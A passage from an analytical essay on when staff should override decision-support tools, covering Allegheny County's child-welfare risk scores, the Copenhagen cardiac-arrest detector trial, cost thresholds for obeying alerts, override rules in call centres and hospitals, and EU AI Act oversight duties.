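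The study also counts a decision as better if it is closer to the corrected score, so a screener who overruled a correct score for an excellent reason would lower the screeners' measured accuracy. The design can therefore show that people catch a tool's clerical errors, but not whether they improve on a tool that is working properly, which Meehl doubted.

One result partly avoids this problem. After investigating referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the agency decided to open a case and provide services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators were not supposed to know the score, so their findings are more independent evidence that the screeners had chosen well. But there are no such findings for the families whose reports the screeners closed.

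### Does experience help?

The screeners in 2016 had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as good at noticing what the score missed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked regularly before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners, who had worked only with it, and 49 temporary screeners.

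For referrals without the flag, an investigation was more likely when the score was too low than when the same score was correct. The difference was about 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones, after adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month. Junior and temporary screeners therefore compensated for the fault as well as senior screeners did. This is reassuring for agencies with high staff turnover, though the data cover less than two years and the newcomers worked alongside people who remembered the old way of working.

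Senior screeners sent more referrals for investigation than junior screeners did at every score. Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for them and 0.8 for senior staff. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain part of the gap in investigation rates.

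Screeners of every kind corrected scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. Across all referrals, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points, but one that was too high reduced it by only 4. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child at risk, and that scores that are too high may also be harder to recognise. The second explanation seems plausible given how the fault worked, because a screener who finds old referrals in the records has a concrete reason to worry but would find no equally definite evidence that a family with a high score is safe.

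Judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. When they received miscalculated sentencing recommendations for violent offences, they tended to follow those that were mistakenly too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. Whether someone corrects a tool may therefore depend on which mistake they most want to avoid, as well as on how well they spot mistakes.

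### Overrides and race

Overrides can each be reasonable and still change how an agency treats a whole group. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny's staff made while using the score with those of a hypothetical agency that investigated every child the tool rated high-risk and nobody else.

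Just before the paper's publication, county employees told the researchers that they had used the wrong data. Among other problems, the variable that identified each child contained errors. The county sent a new dataset, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of rerunning all the analyses. The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

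| | First analysis | After the county's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black children investigated | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Tool alone: white children investigated | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black children investigated | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Workers with the tool: white children investigated | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Tool alone: decisions that were accurate | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Workers with the tool: decisions that were accurate | 46.5% | 50.4% |

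The main finding survived. In the corrected data, the racial gap was 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers. The comparison of accuracy did not survive. The tool had been 4.5 points more accurate than the workers and was now 2 points less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. (A result that changes sign when somebody cleans the data was never very secure.)

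The imaginary agency's racial gap may be wider partly because it investigates more children than the real one did, but the corrected data suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Only 26.4 percent of children scored high enough for the tool's strictest flag, far fewer than the workers investigated. The flag covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still wider than the workers' gap.

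Rittenhouse and colleagues made a more serious objection, that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool and 7.1 points afterwards. By this measure, the workers kept the tool from widening the gap but narrowed the existing gap only slightly. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement when they compared referrals rather than children, over a longer period.

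The software fault also accounts for almost all of an apparent racial difference in screeners' decisions. Between December 2016 and July 2018, referrals about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals about white children with the same displayed score. The fault was more likely to make the score too high for white children, and the difference almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the errors. Screeners seem to have been responding to real differences in the records that the faulty scores did not reflect.

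Allegheny's screeners reduced a racial disparity in the tool by overriding it, but overrides can also widen racial gaps. A 2019 study, cited by both De-Arteaga and colleagues and Cheng and Chouldechova, examined Kentucky judges who received bail recommendations based on a risk assessment. The judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the individual overrides were right in either place.

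### Why overrides are hard to grade

In child protection, overriding a tool often prevents anyone from seeing what happened next, which makes it hard to judge whether the override was right. In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends investigating 1,000 reports. Workers agree with 700 of the recommendations and close the other 300 reports.

| | Investigated | Closed by override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
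| Reports | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Children in danger | 210 | 60 | 270 |
| Children the agency learns are in danger | 210 | 12 | 222 |

The agency visits the 700 families and finds all 210 children who are in danger. It doesn't visit the other 300, so it learns of only the 12 endangered children, out of 60, whom somebody reports again. A manager who checks the records will find that 288 of the 300 overrides, or 96 percent, caused no known harm, when the true figure is 240, or 80 percent.

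Even being right 80 percent of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because 730 of the 1,000 children were safe. Workers who closed 300 reports at random would have been right about 73 percent of the time. The real workers did 7 percentage points better than that, so 21 fewer endangered children were among the closed reports. That is a worthwhile improvement, but an agency that counts only how often overrides turn out well will mostly be measuring how often its tool raises false alarms.

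Hospital prescribing is an extreme case. Doctors in one American health system dismissed about four in five drug allergy warnings, and independent reviewers judged more than 96 percent of those overrides appropriate (Slight, Beeler and Seger, 2016). The doctors may have been very discerning, but so many of the warnings were needless that they could have reached a high rate without much discernment.

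Upward overrides are easier to check. If a tool recommends closing 100 reports and a screener investigates ten of them anyway, the agency will learn whether those ten needed investigating. But it won't know whether she chose the right ten, because nobody investigates the other 90.

The outcome a tool predicts can make it even harder to judge whether workers were right to overrule it. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home, which is much less likely if nobody investigates. The records therefore tend to make a screener's decision look right whether she closes a report or sends it for investigation.

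The worker may also be judging something other than what the tool predicts. A screener may rightly close a report about a high-scoring family because it alleges nothing the law counts as neglect. If a court removes the children 18 months later for some other reason, her decision will count as an error when measured against the outcome the tool predicts. Stapleton and colleagues liken this to evaluating a player's performance at a game she is "not actually playing".

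Ambulance services can more easily find out whether a call taker was right, because a crew usually reaches the patient within hours at most and can say whether he was in cardiac arrest. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the truth now, and prediction, where some uncertainty is unavoidable. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, while most research on people's reluctance to trust algorithms concerns prediction. A call taker deciding whether a patient is breathing is closer to diagnosis, and a screener deciding whether a child will be safe next year is closer to prediction. Call takers may therefore need protecting from trusting a tool too much, and screeners from trusting it too little.

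In child protection, researchers can partly check workers' decisions against hospital records, which include children whom nobody investigated. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, children with the maximum score whose reports the teams closed seemed to fare better afterwards if the team had seen the score. That result was uncertain, but it suggests that workers choose better when they knowingly depart from a tool than when they haven't seen its score.

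## Should an emergency call taker be free to ignore an automated alert?

A team discussing a report about a child can spend ten minutes debating whether to accept a risk score, but a call taker who sees a warning of cardiac arrest has to decide almost at once. In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10 percent. After 15 minutes, hardly anyone survives. A call taker who ignores the warning is making a downward override within seconds, for a patient she cannot see.

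The most useful evidence comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested a cardiac arrest detector on a year of recorded calls and then on live calls in a randomised trial.

### How the Copenhagen detector works

Nurses and paramedics answer Copenhagen's medical emergency calls using a criteria-based guide. Fewer than 1 call in 100 concerns a cardiac arrest, so each of the roughly 65 call takers handles only 10 to 20 such calls a year. In the past they failed to recognise about a quarter of the arrests, and so lost the chance to tell the caller how to give CPR before the ambulance arrived.

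*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes software meant to reduce these misses. A neural network converts the call audio into text. A second program uses all the text so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest, and updates the estimate every second. When the estimate passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the call taker's screen. For example, the estimate rises if the caller says that the patient is unconscious and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips, and the two answers together can set off the alert.

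The developers made the software ignore background noise because an earlier version had mistaken the sounds of passing buses and dragged chairs for the gasps of agonal breathing. This reduced false alerts, but it also means that a gasp the call taker can plainly hear has no effect on the estimate. They had trained the software only on Danish, and it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a strong dialect, or were not with the patient.

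The screen shows the alert without any reasons. It also never shows the opposite message, that the patient is probably not in cardiac arrest.

The text the detector analyses includes the call taker's own questions, so its alerts are not an independent second opinion. If she begins to suspect a cardiac arrest and asks about breathing, the conversation starts to resemble other calls about arrests, and the estimated probability of an arrest may rise. Some alerts will therefore appear when she has already begun to suspect one.

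### Better than call takers on old recordings

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested the software on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were about cardiac arrests that met their criteria. They divided the recordings so that they never tested the software on a call used to train it.

| | Detector | Call takers |
|---|---|---|
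| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

Both the detector and the call taker recognised 655 of the arrests. The detector alone recognised another 117, and the call taker alone recognised only 10. A service that acted whenever either one flagged a possible arrest would have recognised 782, barely more than the detector's 772.

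The detector was working from conversations that trained nurses and paramedics had steered, so these figures don't show that call takers are unnecessary. Nobody knows how many arrests it would have found if the callers had simply talked. The researchers also scored the detector on its output at the end of each recording, when an alert would be too late to help, although they measured its speed separately.

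Blomberg and colleagues opposed letting the software dispatch ambulances on its own, because almost four in five of its alerts were false. They thought it should prompt the call taker to focus on whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

### The trial: accurate alerts, little effect

The live trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software processed 169,049 calls but missed another 57,000 because its servers were too small and kept failing. Whenever it suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the call taker saw the alert. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared what happened in 654 calls where a national registry later confirmed the arrest. They left out some confirmed arrests, such as those where somebody had started CPR before calling.

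| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Call taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the detector was again more sensitive than the call takers (85.0 percent versus 77.5 percent, though the paper's results section gives these two figures in reverse order). The detector was right in 17.8 percent of its alerts, while the call takers were right in 55.8 percent of their own suspicions.

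The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it seems. The researchers designed it to detect a 10-point improvement, the gap between the detector and the call takers in their earlier work. But the comparison included only arrests that the detector had flagged, and these were mostly the easier ones to recognise. Call takers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 percent of them, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, even if call takers had followed every one. A standard calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from a 1.6-point fall in recognition to a 6.8-point rise. A benefit of 3 or 4 points would be well worth having, but the trial was too small to detect it.

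The published accounts also disagree about what call takers were supposed to do when an alert appeared. According to Blomberg and colleagues, they could ignore it, but if they acted on it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues report that call takers had instructions to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, agree that the protocol required these questions, and add that the call taker could ignore the alert after asking them. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the trial, is an author of all three papers.

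The accounts are compatible if the call taker had to repeat the questions and then choose between ignoring the alert and sending the full response. If so, the trial tested a formally compulsory second check rather than a purely optional warning. The trial paper doesn't report how often call takers repeated the questions.

Call takers recognised 93 percent of the arrests in question, so Amann and colleagues are harsh to write that they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. It is fairer to say that the call takers did roughly what they would have done anyway.

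There are several possible reasons. On average, the alert appeared only about 20 seconds before the call taker recognised the arrest herself. More than four in five alerts were false, which is likely to cause alert fatigue. Staff had only hour-long sessions at staff meetings and a month's pilot to learn the system. Zicari and colleagues also wonder whether call takers felt the alerts exposed them as incompetent, or whether those who helped design the alert had preferred one that put little pressure on them. Nobody has tested these explanations.

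Copenhagen put the detector into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial had finished but before its disappointing result was published.

### The case for compulsory obedience

Zicari and colleagues, a large group of ethicists, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists, assessed the system together with some of the people who had introduced it. They identified a dilemma over whether call takers should be free to ignore its alerts. Because the detector finds more cardiac arrests than call takers do, letting them ignore it can be expected to lead to deaths. Requiring them to act on every alert would prevent some of those deaths, but it would also take away human control of the decision and blur who is responsible for it. The group raised the possibility that if a system is accurate enough, call takers should have no discretion over its alerts.

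The argument for requiring call takers to follow alerts is strong. A missed cardiac arrest is no less harmful to the patient because a person, rather than software, missed it. Call takers also miss more arrests than the software, according to the figures, so it is uncomfortable to defend their freedom to ignore alerts by appealing to their professional judgement.

However, even if call takers must obey alerts, a call taker who suspects a cardiac arrest should act on her suspicion when no alert appears. She may understand a German caller whose speech the software cannot process, or hear gasping that it does not register. In the trial, the software was also down for a quarter of all calls, and call takers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared. If they had treated a missing alert as reassurance, they would sometimes have been relying on software that wasn't running.

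Even for alerts, the sensitivity figures are not enough to answer the question, because they leave out the harm caused by acting on false alarms. Prolonged CPR from a bystander may break the ribs of somebody who is not in cardiac arrest, though a conscious patient would probably tell the bystander to stop well before then. The greater danger is that another patient may have to wait because the nearest ambulance and doctor have gone to somebody who did not need them.

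### When is a doubtful alert worth obeying?

We can write the choice as a comparison of two expected harms. Let p be the chance that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Let C_FN be the harm of failing to respond to an arrest (a false negative), and C_FP the harm of sending the full response to someone who is not in arrest (a false positive).

Obeying the alert does harm only if it is false, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. Ignoring it does harm only if it is true, so the expected harm is p × C_FN. Obeying is better when

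p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary response, the call taker should obey any alert that has at least a 1 in 51 chance of being right, or about 2 percent. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

A rule that call takers must obey every alert changes what happens only when a call taker would otherwise have ignored the alert. The probability to put into this formula is therefore the chance that an alert is correct when she doubts it. The detector's positive predictive value, 17.8 percent, would favour obeying every alert, but it includes many alerts for patients to whom she would have sent the full response anyway.

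Blomberg and colleagues give enough figures for a rough estimate. Across both groups of the trial, call takers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the detector had flagged. The detector also raised 4,283 false alerts, and in 1,519 of those calls the call taker had not sent the full response.

| | Arrest | No arrest | Share that were arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call taker recognised the arrest or sent the full response | 600 | 2,764 | 17.8% |
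| Call taker did not | 54 | 1,519 | 3.4% |

(The 17.8 percent in the first row matches the detector's overall figure only by coincidence, because the table leaves out 305 alerts that the trial excluded for other reasons.)

So when call takers did not act on their own, an alert had only about a 3 percent chance of being right. Their doubts were evidently informative. The London study of priority overrides lacked this sort of evidence, as it had too few cases to show whether call takers' hunches were useful.

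But a call taker's doubts may be informative and still not justify ignoring an alert. With 54 arrests and 1,519 false alarms, requiring call takers to obey every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised. That would have been worthwhile if missing an arrest was more than about 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary response. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent.

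The estimate is rough for several reasons. Half the call takers in these figures never saw the alert, so they could not have doubted it, and some might have acted if they had seen it. The two columns also measure different things. For arrests, the researchers recorded whether the call taker recognised the problem, and for false alerts, they recorded which vehicles she sent. She may have sent the full response to some of the 54 patients without realising that their hearts had stopped, in which case obeying the alert would have given them CPR instructions but no faster ambulance. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the 20 seconds or so that prompt obedience could have saved in arrests that call takers eventually recognised.

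Whether a missed arrest is 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response depends partly on how many lives recognition saves. Most people in cardiac arrest die even when the call taker recognises it. In the Dutch study mentioned earlier, three-month survival was 14 percent with recognition and 5 percent without. If recognition caused that whole difference, the 54 extra arrests would have yielded about five more survivors, with roughly 300 unnecessary responses for each. The true number would probably be lower, because the arrests that call takers miss tend to be difficult cases, for instance where the caller cannot reach the patient.

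That trade-off still looks worthwhile on a quiet afternoon. The gains would disappear only if each unnecessary response had about a 1 in 300 chance of leading to another patient's death, and the risk is presumably much smaller when a city has ambulances to spare. It might not be smaller on a night when every crew is out and patients are already waiting. The threshold for acting on an alert therefore depends on how many ambulances are free, which neither the detector nor a fixed rule about obeying it takes into account.

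### Asking again, sending first and other middle courses

A call taker also has several options between the full response and doing nothing, and the formula gives each its own threshold. Asking one more question is justified at a much lower chance of cardiac arrest than sending a doctor is.

Suppose every alert required the call taker to ask again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. If this took 15 seconds, the trial's 5,242 randomised alerts would have taken about 22 hours of call time across the whole staff over 16 months, which is a trivial amount of work.

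The benefit would come from sorting the doubtful alerts into better and worse ones. The totals in this example come from the trial, but the split between the rows is invented.

| Answer to the repeated questions | Arrest | No arrest | Share that were arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly awake or breathing normally | 6 | 1,194 | 0.5% |
| Unclear, or clearly not | 48 | 325 | 12.9% |
| All doubtful alerts | 54 | 1,519 | 3.4% |

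If call takers were required to send the full response only for calls in the second row, they would catch 48 of the 54 missed arrests and send about 7 unnecessary responses for each one caught, instead of 28. They would also be free to ignore an alert about a man they could hear complaining in the background.

Callers' real answers may not sort the calls nearly as well. In the 2014 recordings, call takers had already asked about breathing in 93 percent of the arrests that only the detector caught, and about consciousness in 87 percent, so they usually hadn't forgotten to ask. A caller who mistook gasping for breathing the first time may well do so again. Such gasping, known as agonal breathing, occurs in 55 percent of witnessed arrests, according to Blomberg and colleagues.

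ILCOR's *Optimization of dispatcher assisted (DA) recognition of OHCA*, a review for the international body that assesses resuscitation research, found no approach that did better than the usual two questions about consciousness and breathing. Researchers had tried alternatives such as asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's stomach. No randomised trial had compared the approaches, so asking a different question might still work better than repeating the same one.

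If the Copenhagen protocol did require call takers to repeat the questions, the trial provides no evidence that doing so helped much. Software that kept the alert open until the call taker entered a new answer might have more effect than an instruction given to staff at a meeting. It would also record whether they had asked.

Asking the caller again loses time when the alert is right, but the call taker can send help before hearing the answer. The alert could make the full response the default, with permission to cancel it once the caller confirms that the patient is awake or clearly breathing normally. Turning an ambulance round after a minute wastes much less than letting it complete an unnecessary journey. The confirmation should come after the alert because some patients in the Copenhagen calls were conscious at the start and collapsed while the caller was still on the line.

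Another possibility is to show a doubted alert to a colleague. The trial had 1,573 such alerts, or between three and four a day, and would have had a little over four a day if the servers had never failed. Copenhagen has a doctor on duty in the control room who could listen in on that many calls. This would be far more practical than reviewing every alert, though the colleague would have to join within seconds to help a patient in cardiac arrest.

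The alert could also show how likely an arrest is. The software calculates a probability, but the call taker sees only that it has crossed the threshold, so a borderline case and a near certainty look alike. Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the developers' chosen balance between false alerts and missed arrests. Two levels of alert would allow different rules, such as a compulsory question for a weak alert and a default response for a strong one.

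Showing the words that triggered the alert is less certain to help. If the software had mistaken one Danish word for another, the call taker would notice at once. But Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a prediction and made wrong predictions harder to spot, perhaps because people had too much to read. A call taker coaching someone through CPR has even less attention for reading explanations.

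A default response with a narrow right to cancel seems the most promising of these options for an alert of this kind. It gives weight to the detector's greater sensitivity and lets the call taker cancel only when she has found out something relevant. A busy centre could reasonably begin with the compulsory question instead. No randomised trial has compared either option with the usual freedom to ignore an alert.

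### What later studies add

A Swedish study, *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, again compared a detector with call takers on recorded calls. The software recognised 36 percent of 851 arrests within the first minute, compared with 25 percent for the call takers, and was 28 seconds faster on average, according to Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. This makes it less likely that the Copenhagen results were a local fluke, but it is further evidence that the software can recognise arrests, which was not really in doubt. Puticiu and colleagues also say the Copenhagen trial validated live support, even though showing the alerts made no significant difference.

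*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of which were randomised trials. One of the others, from 2023, examined the Copenhagen detector's errors after its introduction. The detector's sensitivity and positive predictive value had hardly changed, at 84.5 and 17.1 percent. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Much the same things mislead people, although a multilingual call taker has an advantage with language barriers.

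The second randomised trial had a more encouraging result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied a different decision in two Swedish regions: which of several waiting low-priority patients should get an ambulance that had just become free. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. Dispatchers discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and were free to disagree with the software.

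The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for worst. The two groups faced 1,245 such situations in total. Staff chose correctly 68.3 percent of the time with the tool and 62.5 percent without it. This evidence is promising but not strong. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations so that one of the researchers could include it in a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high.

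Still, advice that people could ignore seems to have helped here and not in Copenhagen. The Swedish staff asked for the advice when they needed it, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. The Swedish staff also had time to discuss the choice, and they had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the software did not require an extra vehicle. The Colorado trial of risk scores in child protection, where teams saw the score before their main discussion, had some of the same features. Comparisons across such different jobs prove little, but these suggest that an alert may fail because of when and how it appears, even if staff have no objection to the software.

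Lee and colleagues conclude that call takers should keep the final decision and be able to override the software. This is a reasonable precaution given the limited evidence, but neither trial directly supports it, because neither compared staff who could ignore the software with staff who had to follow it.

The technology in these studies is also getting old. The Copenhagen detector dates from 2018, when its developers could find no ready-made speech recognition that worked for distressed callers speaking Danish. Software has improved a lot since, and a detector built now could probably handle more languages and raise fewer false alerts. How much that strengthens the case for requiring call takers to obey alerts depends on which false alerts disappear. If the new detector stops flagging patients whom call takers can easily tell are awake, the doubtful alerts that remain will be right more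 often, and call takers will have less reason to ignore them.

### When software answers the phone

Some American 911 centres use software to transcribe and translate calls, and some let a voice assistant answer their non-emergency lines. The assistant can take down a noise complaint by itself, and passes the caller to a person if the conversation suggests an emergency. This reverses the arrangement in Copenhagen, where a trained person hears every call and the software can only add a warning. If a voice assistant fails to recognise an emergency, no call taker is listening to override it.

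The same formula applies to the decision to transfer a call, but the harms are very different. An unnecessary transfer takes perhaps a minute of a call taker's time. If leaving an emergency with the assistant is 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary transfer, the assistant should transfer anyone who has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of needing urgent help.

Such a low threshold works only if the software's probabilities are accurate at the bottom of the scale, where errors are hardest to find. Among 20,000 callers with a risk of 1 in 2,000, only about ten would have an emergency, so a centre would need a great many calls to discover that the real risk was twice that. None of the 11 studies in Lee and colleagues' review that developed a new model had assessed its calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match how often events happen, and none had tested the model on independent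 data from elsewhere.

The review found two studies of large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, and both used invented cases. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small model, agreed with paramedics in 76.5 percent of cases, and in 93.8 percent of those where the paramedics were unanimous. In the other, doctors judged a system's advice appropriate in 91 percent of simulated calls. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are a poor guide to what an assistant could do today. But real callers are harder to handle than invented ones because they may be drunk, whispering or holding the phone away from their mouths.

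Letting callers ask for a person at any time is an obvious and inexpensive safeguard, but it will not protect callers who don't realise how serious their problem is. Hannah Royle's father rang 111 because he did not want to burden 999, and a parent like him might be just as reluctant to insist on speaking to a person.

A centre can learn a lot before taking that risk. Helse Bergen, a Norwegian hospital trust, plans to test stroke-recognition software in "shadow mode" before using it on live calls. People handle the calls as usual while the software records what it would have concluded. A 911 centre could test a voice assistant the same way. Call takers would answer the non-emergency line for a few months, and the centre would note each time the assistant would have kept a caller whom they treated as an emergency.

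## Which rules for overriding are in use, and what does the law require?

An emergency call centre can encourage call takers to heed an alert without making it binding. It can ask them to explain an override, require a colleague's agreement, or forbid only the more dangerous kind of override. Child protection agencies can do the same with their forms and scores.

| Rule | Example | What it prevents | What it costs |
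|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Risk scores in the Colorado trials | Harm from the tool's mistakes, if staff notice them | Staff can dismiss correct warnings without explanation |
| Recorded reason | Ohio's case review form | Careless overrides | Time, and stock phrases in place of reasons |
| Second person's consent | Allegheny County's defaults | One person's slip or prejudice | Delay, and pressure to agree with the boss |
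| Upward only | MPDS priorities in the London study | Staff talking themselves out of a strong response | Unnecessary responses that nobody may correct |
| No override | NHS Pathways, for the call taker | Different outcomes for the same answers | No remedy for gaps in the tool, and a temptation to bend the answers |

Agencies often combine these rules. A worker using the SDM risk form may raise the risk level but not lower it, and must give a factual reason and get a supervisor's approval.

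Free override works best when staff have time and good information of their own, as the Colorado screening teams did. But a manager may not be able to tell from the record whether a worker considered a warning and rejected it or never read it.

Requiring a reason for each override adds little work in child protection, where the worker has to write up the case anyway. A call taker coaching someone through CPR can't stop to type, but she could fill in the reason after the call. Somebody then has to read the reasons, and they learn very little if everyone picks "professional judgement" from a menu. The requirement also slightly encourages staff to agree with the tool, because agreeing takes no explanation.

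A second person helps most when she knows something the first doesn't. A supervisor who hears only the screener's summary can question the reasoning but can't notice what the screener left out. The second person also has to be available. Oliver Shelley's parents waited an hour and 41 minutes for a clinician to ring back. An agency can limit the delay by requiring the second person's consent only for the weaker response, as one of the English authorities Kirkman and Melrose visited did.

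Upward-only rules leave overestimates uncorrected and can add more. Suppose a protocol sets the priority too high for 30 calls in 100 and too low for 5. Call takers who may only raise priorities can correct at most five calls, and if they also raise ten calls whose priority was already right, 40 calls now have too high a priority. That may be acceptable if a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted journey. But a service that is short of ambulances will eventually need somebody who can lower a priority, which is roughly what clinicians do in English ambulance services.

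### When the software blocks the user

Hospitals have tested these rules more than call centres have, because prescribing software constantly warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that includes alerts about unnecessary scans, distinguishes three types of alert. A passive alert needs only an acknowledgement, a soft stop lets the doctor continue after giving a reason, and a hard stop prevents the order. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops lift once the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or specialist, so they work like a rule requiring a second person's consent.

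Doctors dismiss most alerts that they are free to dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites dismissal rates of 49 to 96 percent for drug safety warnings. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large hospital system where 53,106 alerts a month interrupted staff and took up about 71 hours of their time. Staff therefore spent roughly five seconds on each alert, which is rarely long enough to think about a patient.

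Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much firmer alert at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert was for combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both can cause dangerous bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop" when ordering one drug for a patient already on the other. The study counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

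| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block changed behaviour far more than ordinary alerts do, but it delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months, although Penn Medicine notes that the delays harmed none of the four.

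If clinicians with the block had otherwise behaved like the comparison group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response anyway. The block therefore added about 85 desired responses, with one known delay for every 21 added. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how much bleeding the block prevented, which the trial didn't measure. The outcome measure was also biased in the block's favour, because a clinician who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would have counted as making the desired response.

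*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared two alerts that warned clinicians against combining warfarin with a group of common painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the customized alert, while the commercial one was passive. The alert requiring a response was no better at preventing the combination. This is a reason to doubt that a compulsory response changes decisions by itself, though managers may still want the record it creates.

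How far this evidence applies elsewhere depends on which action a rule blocks. The Philadelphia software blocked treatment, so a wrong block left the patient without something he needed. If a rule wrongly stops a call taker from cancelling an ambulance, the patient gets an ambulance he didn't need, and any harm falls on somebody else who has to wait. Closer parallels to the Philadelphia software are rules that stop staff from doing more, such as software that automatically closes a report before a screener considers the allegations, or a protocol that prevents a call taker from choosing a stronger response until she finds a clinician.

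Four hospital patients were unharmed by delays of up to three days, but a child with sepsis might not survive a delay of a few hours. Call centres would therefore have more reason than hospitals to check for delays from the first day of any such rule. The Philadelphia researchers found the hospital delays only because they were monitoring for unintended effects.

### The EU AI Act: somebody must be able to say no

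European Union law will soon limit how far a centre can make an AI system's output binding. The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, so organisations may use these systems only under certain conditions. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the relevant entry, which covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritise their dispatch, or triage emergency patients.

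These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations. Article 14, on human oversight, is among those postponed.

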